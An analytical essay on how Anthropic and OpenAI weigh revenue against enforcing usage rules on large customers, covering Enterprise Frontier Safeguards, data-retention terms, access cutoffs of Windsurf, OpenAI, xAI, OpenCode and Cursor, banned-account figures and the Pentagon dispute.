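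Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public testing in November, checks customers' conversations for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. The customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys if it wants, and Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of the text. When the software finds something, it sends the customer's security staff a report containing none of the original text. Neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google runs, the cloud company operates the software, so the text stays on the cloud company's systems throughout.

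Until that system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable. This restored the privacy they had before June, but it meant Anthropic could no longer compare their requests over time. Anthropic kept its classifiers and reserved the right to withdraw the offer in response to misuse. Its *Covered Models* lists the same terms for Fable 5.2, which the company released in November.

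The temporary offer covers only a customer's "own internal business applications". That limit is sensible because a bank knows its employees and already monitors them for wrongdoing, while the maker of a coding tool sells to strangers. But Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude pass zero data retention on to their eligible business customers, on terms it agrees with each maker. It doesn't publish those terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest tool makers have to provide anything in return, such as labels for their users.

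### What the rule cost and who changed it

Anthropic has published no figure for the sales it lost. The closest thing to evidence is Mowshowitz's commentary on the S-1. He lists Fable's retention problems, which he says the filing discusses, among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter, when it grew "only" 45% over three months. He also blames the poor reception of three Opus models, a strong rival model from OpenAI and possibly the season. Nobody outside the company can separate these effects from each other or from that quarter's price cuts. If the rule cost Anthropic 1% of the quarter's revenue, it lost $170 million.

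The loss was probably smaller than the complaints suggest, because a company that refused Fable could keep using older Claude models without having its data stored. If a bank that would have spent $10 million on Fable spent $7 million on Opus instead, Anthropic lost $3 million. Anthropic would have lost the whole amount only if the customer moved to another developer, which became more tempting once OpenAI changed its terms.

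The episode suggests that a developer will sometimes risk sales to see more of what end users do. Anthropic imposed the rule on its most private customers all at once, including on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the companies that bring in almost half of its revenue. It took that risk only for its most dangerous models and left older ones on their previous terms, which fits the idea that a developer will risk more sales for a clearer view when a breach could do it more harm.

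Anthropic's decision to drop its data retention requirement shows that customers have influence too. It designed the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 companies, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said his bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. No single customer seems to have forced the change. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes it to resistance from businesses generally and notes that OpenAI had moved first. Competition for a whole class of customers can therefore lead a developer to loosen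 its terms, even when no customer is big enough to matter alone.

The main thing Anthropic gave up was the ability to have its own staff read the text. It kept the automated comparison of requests over time, which it had said was the purpose of the rule. For a bank, this may be nearly as good as the original rule, because the problems the software looks for include stolen passwords and AI agents that go further than their users intended, and a bank wants to know about both.

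The maker of a coding tool has different interests. If it uses the system and the software detects the fifty, the report goes to the tool maker, which earns money from their subscriptions and would have to admit that its product had helped criminals. Anthropic says the customer's staff "take it from there", and it announced no duty for the customer to report back or remove anyone. Anthropic can still send the tool maker a request for information under its commercial terms, but it would need a reason to ask.

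## Access disputes between developers and coding-tool companies

Between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off several companies' access or gave notice that they would. They objected mostly to who the customer was, not to what its users had typed. A developer can learn that a rival is buying one of its customers, for example, without reading any requests. Some observers conclude that developers restrict access mainly to compete. If so, these disputes are poor evidence of how a developer would respond to ransomware writers using a large customer's account.

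### The case that developers cut off access to compete

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which compete with tools whose makers buy models from the same two developers. When a developer cuts off one of those tool makers, the rival product loses a good model, and some engineers who want that model will move to the developer's own tool. The market-research firm IDC made this argument about OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), which called model access "a competitive instrument" and argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex.

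Owning a coding tool can also make a cutoff less costly under the decision rule. The hypothetical $500 million customer earned the developer $250 million a year in profit, and a cutoff cost $150 million when 40% of the lost business returned at the old price. Suppose the returning engineers instead use the developer's own tool and pay it 50% more for the same usage than the tool maker did, because no intermediary takes a cut. They bring in $300 million and cost $100 million to serve, so the cutoff costs only $50 million and the threshold for acting falls from 15% to 5%. If half of the business returned on these terms, the cutoff would cost nothing, and the developer could drop the tool maker without any evidence of misuse.

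A developer may also worry that a rival could train a model on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. A popular coding tool handles millions of these answers, and a rival frontier developer that bought the tool might want to use them.

Anthropic's terms give it plenty of room to act on these motives. They forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", as quoted by VentureBeat. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), a commentary from a content-marketing publisher, points out that OpenAI and Google rely on narrower bans on training rival models. Almost any coding tool competes with Claude Code, so a literal reading of the clause would let Anthropic drop almost any tool maker. Anthropic still sells to many of them, which means it chooses when to enforce the clause.

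### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf made a coding tool that offered models from several developers. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was reported to be buying the company for $3 billion. According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf did not get direct access to Claude 4 on the day Anthropic released it, while Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin did.

In early June Anthropic went further and withdrew nearly all the capacity it sold Windsurf directly for the older Claude 3.x models. *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf's new owner, Cognition, now hosts, says Anthropic gave less than a week's notice. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and warned that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry".

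Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. He said selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships.

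The shortage may well have been real, but it can't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf. Anthropic could have reduced every tool maker's share a little or raised its prices. Instead, it cut capacity for Windsurf, which a rival was about to buy. Kaplan's two reasons still fit together, because if Anthropic had to cut a customer's capacity, it made sense to choose one it expected to lose anyway.

Windsurf responded by buying capacity from other suppliers and offering Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount. It removed free users' direct access to the Claude 3.x models but let them connect their own Anthropic API keys. On 16 July, paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. By then OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had collapsed, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, was buying the company instead. Anthropic resumed supply after its stated objection no longer applied, which supports Kaplan's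 account of the motive.

A cutoff also does less harm to legitimate users if they can bring their own API keys. An engineer with her own key has a contract with Anthropic and pays it directly, so she can keep using Claude inside a tool that has lost its own access. In the example of the million users and the fifty ransomware writers, Anthropic could suspend the tool maker and still serve anyone who opened an account. The fifty could open accounts too, but Anthropic would then see each one's requests separately and could close accounts individually. Many of the other users would probably not open an account, because of the effort or the API price.

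The short notice Windsurf received shows that a developer can also act quickly by reducing supply without ending the contract. Anthropic's standard terms now provide for 30 days' notice before it terminates a commercial contract, but supplying much less under a contract does not terminate it. It is not publicly known whether Windsurf's contract guaranteed it any capacity.

### OpenAI loses its own access, July 2025

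Anthropic next cut off OpenAI itself. Wired reported the cutoff on Friday, 1 August 2025. OpenAI had lost API access that Tuesday, 29 July, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, though many accounts date the cutoff to August.

Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's next large model, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that its use was "industry standard" and the decision was disappointing. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety.

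OpenAI and Anthropic may have been describing different activities. OpenAI defended testing Claude, while Anthropic complained that OpenAI's engineers were coding with it. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, summed up OpenAI's position as "Testing, not training". But Anthropic's clause was broad enough that OpenAI could break it if its engineers used Claude to write software for GPT-5, even without training anything on Claude's answers.

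Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception suggests Anthropic wanted only to stop a rival from building with Claude, rather than to hurt OpenAI however it could. The exception was also easy to grant, because safety tests use little computing and Anthropic benefits when other developers can compare models fairly.

OpenAI was probably a small customer, so Anthropic had little revenue to lose. OpenAI had its own coding models, and an ordinary company's engineers spend far less on Claude than a tool maker with a million users does.

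### xAI and OpenCode, January 2026

Engineers at xAI used Claude inside Cursor until January 2026, when the Claude models stopped responding to them. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that Cursor had described this as a new policy Anthropic was enforcing "for all its major competitors", according to a report by the journalist Kylie Robison that VentureBeat cited.

Anthropic cut off one company's staff without affecting Cursor's other users. The same kind of targeted sanction would solve the problem of the fifty ransomware writers. VentureBeat's sources credited Cursor with a "pivotal role in the discovery", but the article did not explain what Cursor did. Cursor was probably well placed to help, since a tool maker usually knows which business an engineer's account belongs to.

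Criminals would be harder to find than xAI's engineers, who probably shared a company plan or at least an email domain. Fifty ransomware writers would sign up separately under invented names. Cursor also gave up little by cooperating, because xAI's engineers could still choose other models in the same tool. The case shows that a large intermediary can remove particular end users at a developer's request, but not that it would look for them on its own initiative.

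In a memo quoted by Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*, Wu called the news both bad and good, because xAI would lose some productivity but now had a strong push to develop its own coding products and models. xAI had been training models for years and would have built better ones anyway. Still, a developer that cuts off a capable customer gives it one more reason to become independent, and once it does, the developer's usage policy no longer binds it.

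The same week, Anthropic confirmed that it had blocked outside coding tools from running on its consumer subscriptions. The best-known was OpenCode, which is free and open-source. When subscribers logged in to Claude through OpenCode, it sent Anthropic's servers the same identifying signals as Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The servers treated the traffic as Claude Code's, so the subscriber's flat monthly fee covered it.

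Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, gave technical reasons for the block. He said outside tools caused bugs and unusual usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed Claude. Critics thought the reason was money. The most expensive subscription cost $200 a month, and one programmer estimated that a month of heavy use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. If Anthropic's costs were half of its API price, as in the decision rule, $1,000 of use would cost it $500, which is $300 more than the subscriber paid.

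A heavy user of Claude Code could also lose Anthropic money, but Anthropic could limit how fast its own tool used the model. An agent in OpenCode could write, test and fix code all night without that limit. Pricing therefore gives Anthropic a genuine reason for the block, and it applies to any tool, regardless of Anthropic's relationship with the developer.

The block also helped Claude Code, whether or not that was its purpose. An engineer who wanted to use Claude in OpenCode now had to pay the API price, perhaps $1,000, for work that Claude Code offered for $200. No independent tool maker can compete for long with a supplier that charges end users a fifth of the wholesale price. A developer can therefore severely disadvantage a rival tool through pricing, without closing the rival's account.

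Anthropic's abuse filters automatically banned some subscribers' accounts. Anthropic called this a mistake and began to reverse it. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the block "very customer hostile", while another developer thought a polite message was the gentlest response Anthropic could have chosen. OpenCode launched a $200 plan that reportedly went through a business API, and said it would work with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their subscriptions in OpenCode. OpenAI was evidently willing to offer the arrangement Anthropic had just ended, at least while it had customers to win.

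### OpenAI gives Cursor notice, August 2026

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February and agreed in June to buy Cursor. In July it released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor and offered on every Cursor plan, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk called it an "Opus-class model", meaning it matched Anthropic's Opus models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, so the xAI engineers whom Anthropic had shut out in January now worked for the owner of one of Claude's biggest outlets.

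On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had but get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release.

OpenAI's stated reason was distrust. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. State of AI describes that violation as distillation. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor or its users of any breach. Shah and Kalia of Reuters noted that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of control. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost the right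 to cancel on those grounds.

OpenAI also gave a safety reason, saying that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them, and named Astra. Three weeks earlier, it had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the most serious in its own framework. Of these disputes, this one came closest to involving misuse by end users, but OpenAI was worried about what might happen under a new owner and cited no actual attack.

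Musk replied that he couldn't care less. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, though he had a clear reason to play down the loss. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure. Developers could still use their own OpenAI keys in Cursor at the ordinary price. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) argued that the loss would hurt Cursor less than it would have in June, because Cursor now had Grok 4.5.

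The Next Web also pointed out a gap in European law. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have been able to leave a provider on two months' notice and move their data within another 30 days. Nobody has ruled on whether access to a model counts as a cloud service, and even if it does, the rules don't protect a customer whose provider ends the service. Cursor got 76 days because of its contract, which its users had never seen.

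### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing it devoted to Claude in Cursor, even though a rival had bought Cursor. Fourteen months earlier, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf because of reports that a rival would buy it.

State of AI proposes two explanations for the change. It says that Claude is the most heavily used model family in Cursor, so Anthropic would have lost a great deal of revenue by enforcing its terms against Cursor. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, so it would have been enforcing those terms "against its own landlord". Anthropic has not confirmed either explanation, and Brown called Cursor a trusted partner.

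The rental contract covers about 220,000 AI chips, according to Wccftech. Three months' rent at the full rate would equal 38% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026. Either side can end the contract at short notice, so both had reason to avoid a dispute.

The same tool can be a big customer for one developer and a small one for another. Suppose, with invented figures, that Cursor spends $1 billion a year on outside models, 60% of it with Anthropic and 5% with OpenAI. At the earlier margin and rate of returning business, a cutoff would cost Anthropic $180 million a year and OpenAI $15 million. OpenAI would then act once it saw a 1.5% chance of a $1 billion loss, and Anthropic only at 18%. The two developers could therefore make opposite decisions even if they held the same opinion of Musk.

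The contrast between Windsurf and Cursor is the best evidence in these disputes that dependence makes a developer more tolerant. But it is only one pair of cases, and they differed in other ways. OpenAI was Anthropic's closest rival, while xAI was further behind. Large customers can negotiate their own contracts, so Anthropic may have had no clause that let it leave when Cursor changed hands. State of AI's headline says that Anthropic "should" drop Cursor under its terms, but a clause that permits a cutoff does not require one. Dropping Cursor would also have annoyed a great many engineers who had done nothing wrong.

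### OpenAI changes its mind, December 2026

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build, after its own models. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) that the deal would also bring the Astra models to more developers and businesses.

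OpenAI said that the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible. It did not describe the protections, but they may limit SpaceX's use of those outputs to train Grok, which was the obvious risk after Musk's testimony.

The reversal weakens IDC's argument. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to move engineers from Cursor to Codex, it probably would not have returned with its best model, especially to a tool that now carried a competitor's name. The agreement fits better with the view that developers have bargaining power. OpenAI threatened to leave, withheld its newest models for three months, and got stronger terms.

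A sceptic could point out that SpaceX's record of broken contracts was the same in December as in August, and that Astra was no less capable. OpenAI may simply have wanted the business back, and the protections may be modest. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the contract, but in both, OpenAI ended up supplying a company it had publicly said it couldn't trust.

### Customers who leave

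Customers can also end the relationship, usually without announcing it. Spellbook, the contract-review company, had built its product partly on Claude when Anthropic launched its own legal plugin on 2 February 2026. According to *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI (2026 Guide)* (Pajkovic, 2026), a page on Spellbook's own website, shares in legal publishers fell the same day, and RELX, one of the largest, had its steepest one-day drop since 1988.

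At first the competition seemed to help Spellbook. The company told Sacra that its weekly demonstrations for lawyers rose from about 200 in December to 450 after the publicity around Claude (*AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*). In April, Spellbook was still advertising to lawyers with the words "Get Claude for Law". By November it had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report cited in Sacra's profile of Anthropic.

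Spellbook had good reason to leave Claude rather than wait to lose access. Its payments helped fund a competing product, and Anthropic had shown with Windsurf that it could cut off a company it saw as a rival.

But price may have mattered as well. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts once customers had used up what they had bought in advance, which gave OpenAI a chance to win their business. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity*, a newsletter post based on another report in The Information, described how OpenAI's deep discounts had drawn business from Anthropic. Rippling, a staff-management software company, had switched its coding work to OpenAI. OpenAI had also given discounts to the coding-tool maker Replit, the teaching company DataCamp and a US bank. Any of these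 companies might have moved for the lower price alone.

These departures matter for enforcement because they show that customers are willing to leave, and a better price was enough for Rippling. A tool maker angry about an investigation could take the same discount and cite price as its reason for leaving. However, a developer terrified of losing large accounts would have cut its prices sooner than Anthropic did. Anthropic held out for a while and lost some business, although its discounts and price cuts noticeably reduced its third-quarter revenue.

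### What the disputes prove about misuse

The table sorts the developers' decisions by the customer's size, the grounds for acting and any sanction. It includes Anthropic's decision to keep Cursor as a customer, because Anthropic had grounds to act against Cursor but didn't.

| Decision | Customer's size | Main ground | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Mid-sized tool maker, with a reported price of $3 billion | Competition, with capacity second | Lost most direct supply on under a week's notice; paying users regained direct Claude access in July |
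| Anthropic and OpenAI, July 2025 | Large company, but probably a small customer | Competition | Lost API access, except for benchmarking and safety tests |
| Anthropic and xAI, January 2026 | One company among Cursor's users | Competition | Staff lost Claude in Cursor |
| Anthropic and OpenCode, January 2026 | Individual subscribers paying up to $200 a month | Pricing and reliability | Lost the use of subscriptions in outside tools; the API stayed open |
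| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | Very large tool maker, but OpenAI had about 5% of its traffic | Distrust of the new owner, with safety second | 76 days' notice and no new models; OpenAI reversed this in December |
| Anthropic and Cursor, August 2026 | Very large tool maker and probably a leading customer | Competition was available as a ground | None; Anthropic promised more capacity |

None of these sanctions was a response to misuse by a tool's users. The developers were willing to upset well-known companies, but there is no sign that any of those companies supplied a large share of the developer's revenue. Probably only Cursor supplied that much of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic kept it as a customer.

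A cutoff for competition also has a benefit that a cutoff for misuse lacks. Call that benefit B, the profit a developer expects to gain by weakening a rival or keeping its model out of a rival's hands. The developer then acts when

p × L + B > m × R × (1 − r)

For the $500 million customer, the right side is $150 million. If B is also about $150 million, the developer will cut off a rival on even the slightest suspicion of misuse. If the customer is not a rival, B is zero and the threshold stays at 15%. A developer could therefore cut off competitors readily while tolerating a non-competing tool maker whose users write ransomware. The developer also has a financial reason to look harder for misuse at a tool that a rival owns, so outsiders might doubt even a well-founded accusation.

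Defenders of the developers reply that capacity was short and somebody had to go without. This is a fair point about Windsurf in 2025, but developers still choose who gets the capacity they have. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity even though it was paying extra for short-term computing.

Anthropic's contracts forbid customers to build rival models, and OpenAI and xAI lost access for breaking this rule, which they had accepted. This shows that Anthropic will enforce at least one of its rules against powerful companies. But the rule protects Anthropic's own business, and Anthropic bears the loss when someone breaks it, whereas most of the harm from ransomware falls on other people.

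The rule against rivals was also easier to apply than a rule against ransomware, because suspected ransomware is seldom as clear-cut. News reports had said that OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5, and xAI was obviously a competitor.

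## What developers have done when paying customers broke the rules

Anthropic estimates that customers it found breaking its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate appeared in the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October and again in the amended version of 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

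Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $33.24 billion, so the customers that broke the rules together paid it between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. That is at least as much as an average top-five customer paid, which was about 5% of revenue, or $1.66 billion. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published a comparable number.

In August and September, Anthropic expanded its systems for finding violations and restricting the accounts responsible, EconoTimes reported from the first filing. The company expects these customers' share of its revenue to shrink. It warned investors that the effort could reduce revenue and growth and make its results less predictable, but did not say when or by how much.

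### Giving up revenue, or collecting it first

The disclosure can be read as evidence that Anthropic gives up substantial revenue to enforce its rules. It became stricter in the last full quarter before it published its S-1, when slower growth could have deterred the investors it hoped to attract. If rule-breakers also supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in that quarter, they brought in $850 million to $1.2 billion. Cutting them all off at the start of July would have lost Anthropic $510 million to $710 million of revenue, assuming 40% of the business came back by other routes. At the 50% margin used in the decision rule, that is $250 million to $360 million of profit, which would have increased the quarter's $567 million operating loss by about half.

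The actual cost in that quarter was probably much smaller, since the expansion began only in August. Revenue still grew 47% over the previous quarter. Mowshowitz did not list enforcement as a reason for the slower growth.

A less flattering reading is that Anthropic had already been paid, since the estimate covers revenue it recorded before it limited or ended these accounts' access. At a 50% margin, it made $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion of profit on them. Anthropic described this delay between providing the service and catching the breach as common across the industry, and a company that bills by use could hardly avoid it altogether.

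But the gap also rewards a developer for detecting breaches slowly. The hypothetical $500 million customer brings in about $21 million of profit a month, so a developer that takes six months to notice a breach earns about $125 million before it has to decide how to respond. Because the decision rule is based only on future revenue, a developer could apply it strictly to every customer it catches and still profit from catching them late. This could happen simply because the developer spends too little on detection, without any account manager asking for leniency.

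Both readings can be true if Anthropic was slow to act before August and strict afterwards. The main question is then how much it knew in July. If its staff had already flagged many of these accounts and left them open, the company was lenient until it had to disclose its finances to investors. If the new systems found the accounts for the first time, it had previously been unable to detect them. In either case, the coming share sale may have prompted the clean-up, because a company selling shares has strong legal reasons to find out whether some of its revenue is likely to disappear.

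### Who the customers might have been

Anthropic did not identify the customers or divide the estimate by type of breach. The total combines revenue from customers such as ransomware gangs, which break the usage policy, and companies that resell Claude without permission, which break the commercial terms. The distinction matters because the disputes with rivals suggest that developers more readily enforce rules that protect their own business, such as those against unauthorized resale, than rules that protect other people.

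Unauthorised resellers buy access to Claude and sell it on, often to people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's report *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) attributed up to $2.3 billion of Anthropic's revenue to buyers of this "grey" access. That figure is the top of Anthropic's range for revenue from all kinds of breach combined. Resale may well make up a large part of it, but the published accounts of the filing don't attribute the whole sum to resale.

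If resale does dominate, cutoffs cost developers less revenue than they seem to, but also achieve less. Vedomosti describes middlemen constantly looking for replacements for blocked accounts, and Anthropic warned that users and their revenue might return that way. In the decision rule, r would then be high, as it was for Meta's Chinese advertisers.

The customers' sizes are also unknown, though other figures in the filing offer a clue. According to Sacra, customers that each spent less than $100,000 over twelve months supplied 26% of Anthropic's revenue. If all the rule-breakers came from this group, they would account for between 19% and 27% of the group's spending. That would be a surprisingly large share, so some of the rule-breakers were probably larger customers. But this inference is weak, because a reseller with a thousand accounts may count as a thousand small customers, and accounts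 shared by many people are likely to be heavily used.

The estimate also doesn't show how quickly Anthropic acted, because a large problem dealt with quickly can produce the same total as a small one left for most of a year. If new rule-breakers arrive every month who together spend $100 million a month, and Anthropic catches each of them after two months, then at any time rule-breakers are paying it $200 million a month. That comes to $1.8 billion over nine months, which is within the estimated range. The total would be the same if each month's new arrivals spent only $20 million a month and Anthropic took ten months to catch them.

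The estimate can also overstate or understate misuse. It counts all the revenue from a customer that broke the rules, though a good deal of that revenue may come from legitimate work. It also leaves out every breach that Anthropic has not found, and Anthropic said the number might change as its monitoring improves. If a company with a large coding tool removed fifty ransomware writers from it after a phone call from Anthropic, the estimate would probably not include that company's revenue, because Anthropic would have had no need to restrict its account.

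### Millions of banned accounts

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The number fell from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

The nearly eightfold jump could mean that Anthropic got better at finding violations, that it became quicker to ban people, or that far more people were breaking the rules. Successful appeals suggest that some bans were mistaken. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed, according to Anthropic (2026). Half a year later there were 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, which was nearly 11% of the bans appealed but fewer than one in 250 of all bans. More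 of the later bans may have been wrong, or Anthropic may have reviewed the appeals more generously.

A rising number of bans can also be a sign that bans aren't working, because a reseller that opens a new account each time it loses one can be banned many times. Anthropic said in February 2026 that one network selling access to Claude had operated more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Banning all of those accounts would add more than 20,000 to the count but stop only one business.

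The count of banned accounts is almost useless for judging how Anthropic treats large customers. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. If each had a single account and Anthropic had banned them all in the first half of the year, they would have made up 0.1% of the 11.4 million banned accounts. The company would have lost about three-quarters of its revenue, but readers could not have detected the bans from the total, which Anthropic rounds to the nearest hundred thousand.

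Anthropic's count of banned accounts does not separate free accounts from paying ones, or app use from API use. It also combines violations of the usage policy with violations of the consumer terms, the commercial terms and the rules on supported countries. It leaves out large customers that only received a warning or had their usage throttled. A whole organisation can lose access at once, according to a programmer's blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, but Anthropic does not report how often that happens. The figures for July to December 2026 will be the first to cover the stricter enforcement of August and September.

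OpenAI publishes less on this subject. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for user data and the number of reports of child-abuse material to the US clearing house, but no total for banned accounts. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the clearing house and Anthropic made 15,079. The difference reflects the size of ChatGPT's audience more than how strict each company is.

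European law requires OpenAI to report its moderation decisions in more detail, but only for some services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, its catalogue of custom chatbots, a forum for developers and the video generator Sora. The list omits the API, through which coding tools buy access to OpenAI's models. The figures are hard to compare with other companies' because OpenAI records warnings to users as suspensions and counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content. Anthropic's European reports also cover only certain features of its own app.

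In its descriptions of particular cases, OpenAI counts operations rather than accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. These included influence campaigns and malware projects, and some of the people behind them moved between different companies' models. OpenAI linked one of the networks it had shut down to an operation Anthropic had exposed, which was possible only because Anthropic had published its findings.

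Google also reports disabling accounts but gives no total to compare with Anthropic's. Google (2026) described frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models by collecting their answers, and said it had disabled the accounts involved in the malicious activity it found. Some of those companies may have been paying customers, but the rule they broke protects Google's own investment.

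Individual cases show more than totals about how a developer treats a known company. In four cases, the customer was a named organisation, and two of those organisations had armies.

### Companies under Chinese control

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, including China. It already refused to sell in China, but a Chinese group could still buy Claude through a subsidiary in, for instance, Singapore. Anthropic argued that the law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with China's intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries were. It also feared they would use Claude's answers to train competing models.

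An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* at the time that the decision would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither explained how the company calculated its figure. If the cost was $300 million a year, it equalled about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and more than half of what each of its two largest customers paid that year.

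This is the largest sum Anthropic is known to have voluntarily given up to restrict who may use its models. But the customers had not broken any rule before Anthropic changed its rules. Anthropic could enforce the new rule using ownership records, without knowing what anyone typed, which made it much easier than finding ransomware writers. Anthropic didn't name the customers, so the loss may have come from a few big accounts or hundreds of small ones.

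The decision also benefited Anthropic. Several large Chinese technology groups train their own models, so cutting off their subsidiaries denied Claude to competitors. It also supported Anthropic's campaign in Washington for tighter controls on selling AI chips to China. B was therefore above zero in the decision rule for rivals, but it is hard to judge by how much, and a company that cared only about money might still have kept the customers.

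Some of the Chinese-controlled companies that lost direct access to Anthropic's models have probably come back through resellers, although Anthropic's terms have prohibited any purchase by such companies since September 2025. The 5% to 7% may therefore include some of the revenue that Anthropic had said it was giving up.

Anthropic may not remain free to decide whether to serve customers linked to China. Zhou (2026) reported in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warned in its S-1 of future US laws or orders that could stop it from serving them and require technical controls on access. Such rules would also bind its American competitors, so a customer that Anthropic turned away could not simply switch to OpenAI.

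### The Pentagon and the limits on military use

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a two-year contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. A dispute began because the department wanted the usage rules removed so that it could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

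Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the military and supplied Claude on classified networks, was also involved in the dispute. In February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the month before. A Pentagon official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted Palantir to ask whether Claude had been used. Anthropic denied that it had discussed particular operations with partners, beyond routine technical conversations.

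The two accounts leave it unclear when Anthropic learned of the use and from whom. If the official was right, Anthropic had to ask Palantir, its intermediary, what the military had done, and Palantir told the military that Anthropic had asked. Palantir had good reason to do so, since the military is one of its most important customers. A coding-tool maker might likewise tell a valued client that an AI developer had asked about it.

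Nobody has established that the operation broke Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic announced no penalty for it. The dispute was over what the contract would allow from then on. In February, after Anthropic refused to back down, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The department also designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

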